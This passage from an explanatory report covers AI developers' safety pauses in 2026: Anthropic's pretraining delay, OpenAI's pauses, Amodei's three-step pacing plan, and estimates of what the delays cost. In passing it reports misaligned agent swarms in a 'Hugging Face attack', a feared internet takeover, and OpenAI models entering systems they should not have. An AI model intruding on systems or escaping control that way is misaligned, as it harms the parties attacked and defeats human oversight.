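Amodei called the delay "very substantial". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), his reason is that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate of the same delay from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works and which published the alignment roadmap described in the previous section. In the group's model, postponing pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime and most of the progress still happens. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

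Both can be right, because they measure different losses. A company that releases a model late can lose months of sales while its research continues almost as before. For safety, the delay to research matters more. The seemingly minor 14-day rule slows research more because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These are medians from very wide ranges.

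Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI systems start improving themselves, in which case six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

The company's own account is also the only evidence for much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. It still accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic had mentioned it in October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

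### Whether rivals gained

There is no clear sign that the pauses changed the order of the leading companies. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within weeks of its August pause. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, so customers barely noticed the delay to the next generation.

Google did not pause when its rivals did in the autumn. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claims that the last ranks first on an index of coding agents, Freedom Bunker reports. Google must have trained most of these models before its rivals' pauses could have helped it, so the releases don't show that it gained from the pauses. But a leader that pauses has to watch for rival releases like these.

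If pauses of a few weeks do little harm to a company's position, companies can pause more often than they claim. But the effect of a late pretraining run would only become visible when the resulting model comes out, well into 2027, so it is too early to say that the delay did no harm.

### Slowing down together

In September, before any of Anthropic's own pretraining delays were public, Amodei asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for much more time than any company would give up alone. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, about 7% of one year.

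Amodei changed his mind about speed for two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that such a swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time. Greenblatt and Larsen make the same argument for pausing late.

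His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China. Acting together would let developers take the time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the race model, he wants everyone to raise *s* at once, so that nobody's position changes.

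The evaluators could confirm that a competitor is taking precautions without publishing how capable its next model is. This matters because, in the race model, knowledge of capabilities raises the danger, and an agreement to depart from the race's natural outcome needs a way to check that everyone keeps to it.

Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR began work at Anthropic in the autumn. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given the evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

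The other steps have gone less well. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the plan but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could hold back releases instead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to talk about AI safety, but not to slow down.

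In November, Amodei (2026) asked Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That is far short of a year or two, but the law would bind all American developers, so a leader that obeyed it would lose ground only to Chinese developers. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown and thinks it would need an agreement with China, because the American lead is far too short.

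### What leaders have been willing to give up

The pauses suggest that leaders will stop for weeks when an incident forces them to. OpenAI paused twice, each time after its models had entered systems they should not have. It's hard to call this choosing to spend a lead on safety, since a company whose models attack other companies would have to stop for legal reasons alone.

Anthropic's November delay fits this pattern less well. The company had not had an incident of that size, though Amodei had urged every developer to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. The delay also came around the time of a stock market listing, when a reputation for caution may have been valuable. The shares rose by about 8% on the day Amodei published the details. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

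No leader has yet knowingly let a rival take first place for the sake of safety. The restricted release of Mythos Preview comes closest. Amodei later wrote that by holding the model back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the meantime, which supports his claim. But Anthropic could use the model internally throughout, as it had used the first Claude in 2022. In both cases the company gave up sales and publicity but continued its research.

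That is a real sacrifice, and it provides some of the things described in earlier sections, such as time for defenders. But it does not provide the halt to capability research that Plan C needs once the leader's AI could do most of that research itself. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

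The decision due in January is a small test. If Anthropic's security and alignment work is unfinished by then and Google or OpenAI has moved ahead, the company will have to choose between its own standard and its competitive position. It has said only that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied.
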